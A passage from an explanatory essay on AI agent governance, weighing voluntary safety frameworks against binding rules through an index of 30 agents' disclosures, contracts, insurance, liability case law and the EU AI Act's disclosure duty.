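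A company that published nothing about testing may still have tested its agents. The Index used only public information, mostly in English and Mandarin, and left out specialized agents. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their evidence supports this conclusion about disclosure, but it does not show that requiring companies to publish more would make their agents safer.

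It is also unclear how many companies the problem affects. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. A company can also experiment with agents without letting them make payments. Russo and Choi's higher figure comes from organizations that volunteered to report on their AI practices, so it is not representative either.

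Rapid change is a weaker argument against binding rules for some duties than for others. Even if companies haven't agreed on the best way to control an agent, they can report serious incidents, keep records and tell people when they are dealing with AI. A law that prescribed a particular monitoring method or approval limit could become outdated much sooner than one that required these duties.

### How voluntary rules gain force

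A contract can make a voluntary rule binding between two companies. The tax adviser could refuse to buy an agent unless the software firm promised to follow NIST's framework or obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the firm broke its promise, the adviser could sue.

The Index found standards for business software more often than safety frameworks, possibly because customers demand them. Five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standards, while ten had no documented safety framework. Government purchasing can make a standard hard for suppliers to ignore. For example, one of these standards, FedRAMP, is a US government security programme for cloud services, and suppliers generally need its authorization to sell such services to federal agencies.

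Insurers could have a similar effect by offering lower premiums, or any cover at all, only to companies that follow a recognized framework. They have a growing reason to take an interest. A report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though there were few such cases in 2021, before ChatGPT. According to the article, standard policies also leave significant gaps, so the tax adviser should check that its insurance covers an agent's mistakes.

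Courts can also use voluntary advice to decide what a careful company would have done, even when no law refers to that advice as Colorado's original AI statute did. They can require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 US case, tugboats towing coal barges sailed into a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held their owner responsible for the loss, although most tugs had no such radios. By the same reasoning, a software firm might not escape liability by showing that its competitors also leave out a cheap name check.

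Binding rules still carry more weight in court than voluntary advice. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the product only departs from voluntary advice, the injured person has to persuade the court that the advice describes the safety people are entitled to expect.

### Disclosure before and after the law

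The EU AI Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI began on 2 August 2026, which offers a way to test whether binding rules make a difference. At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented practice of telling people this by default.

Researchers could re-examine the same agents and compare changes in this kind of disclosure with changes in the publication of internal safety results, which the Act does not generally require. If disclosure rose sharply and safety reporting did not, the law would be the most likely cause. If both rose equally, pressure from customers or the press might explain the change. They would also have to use the agents, because a company can document a notice that few people see.
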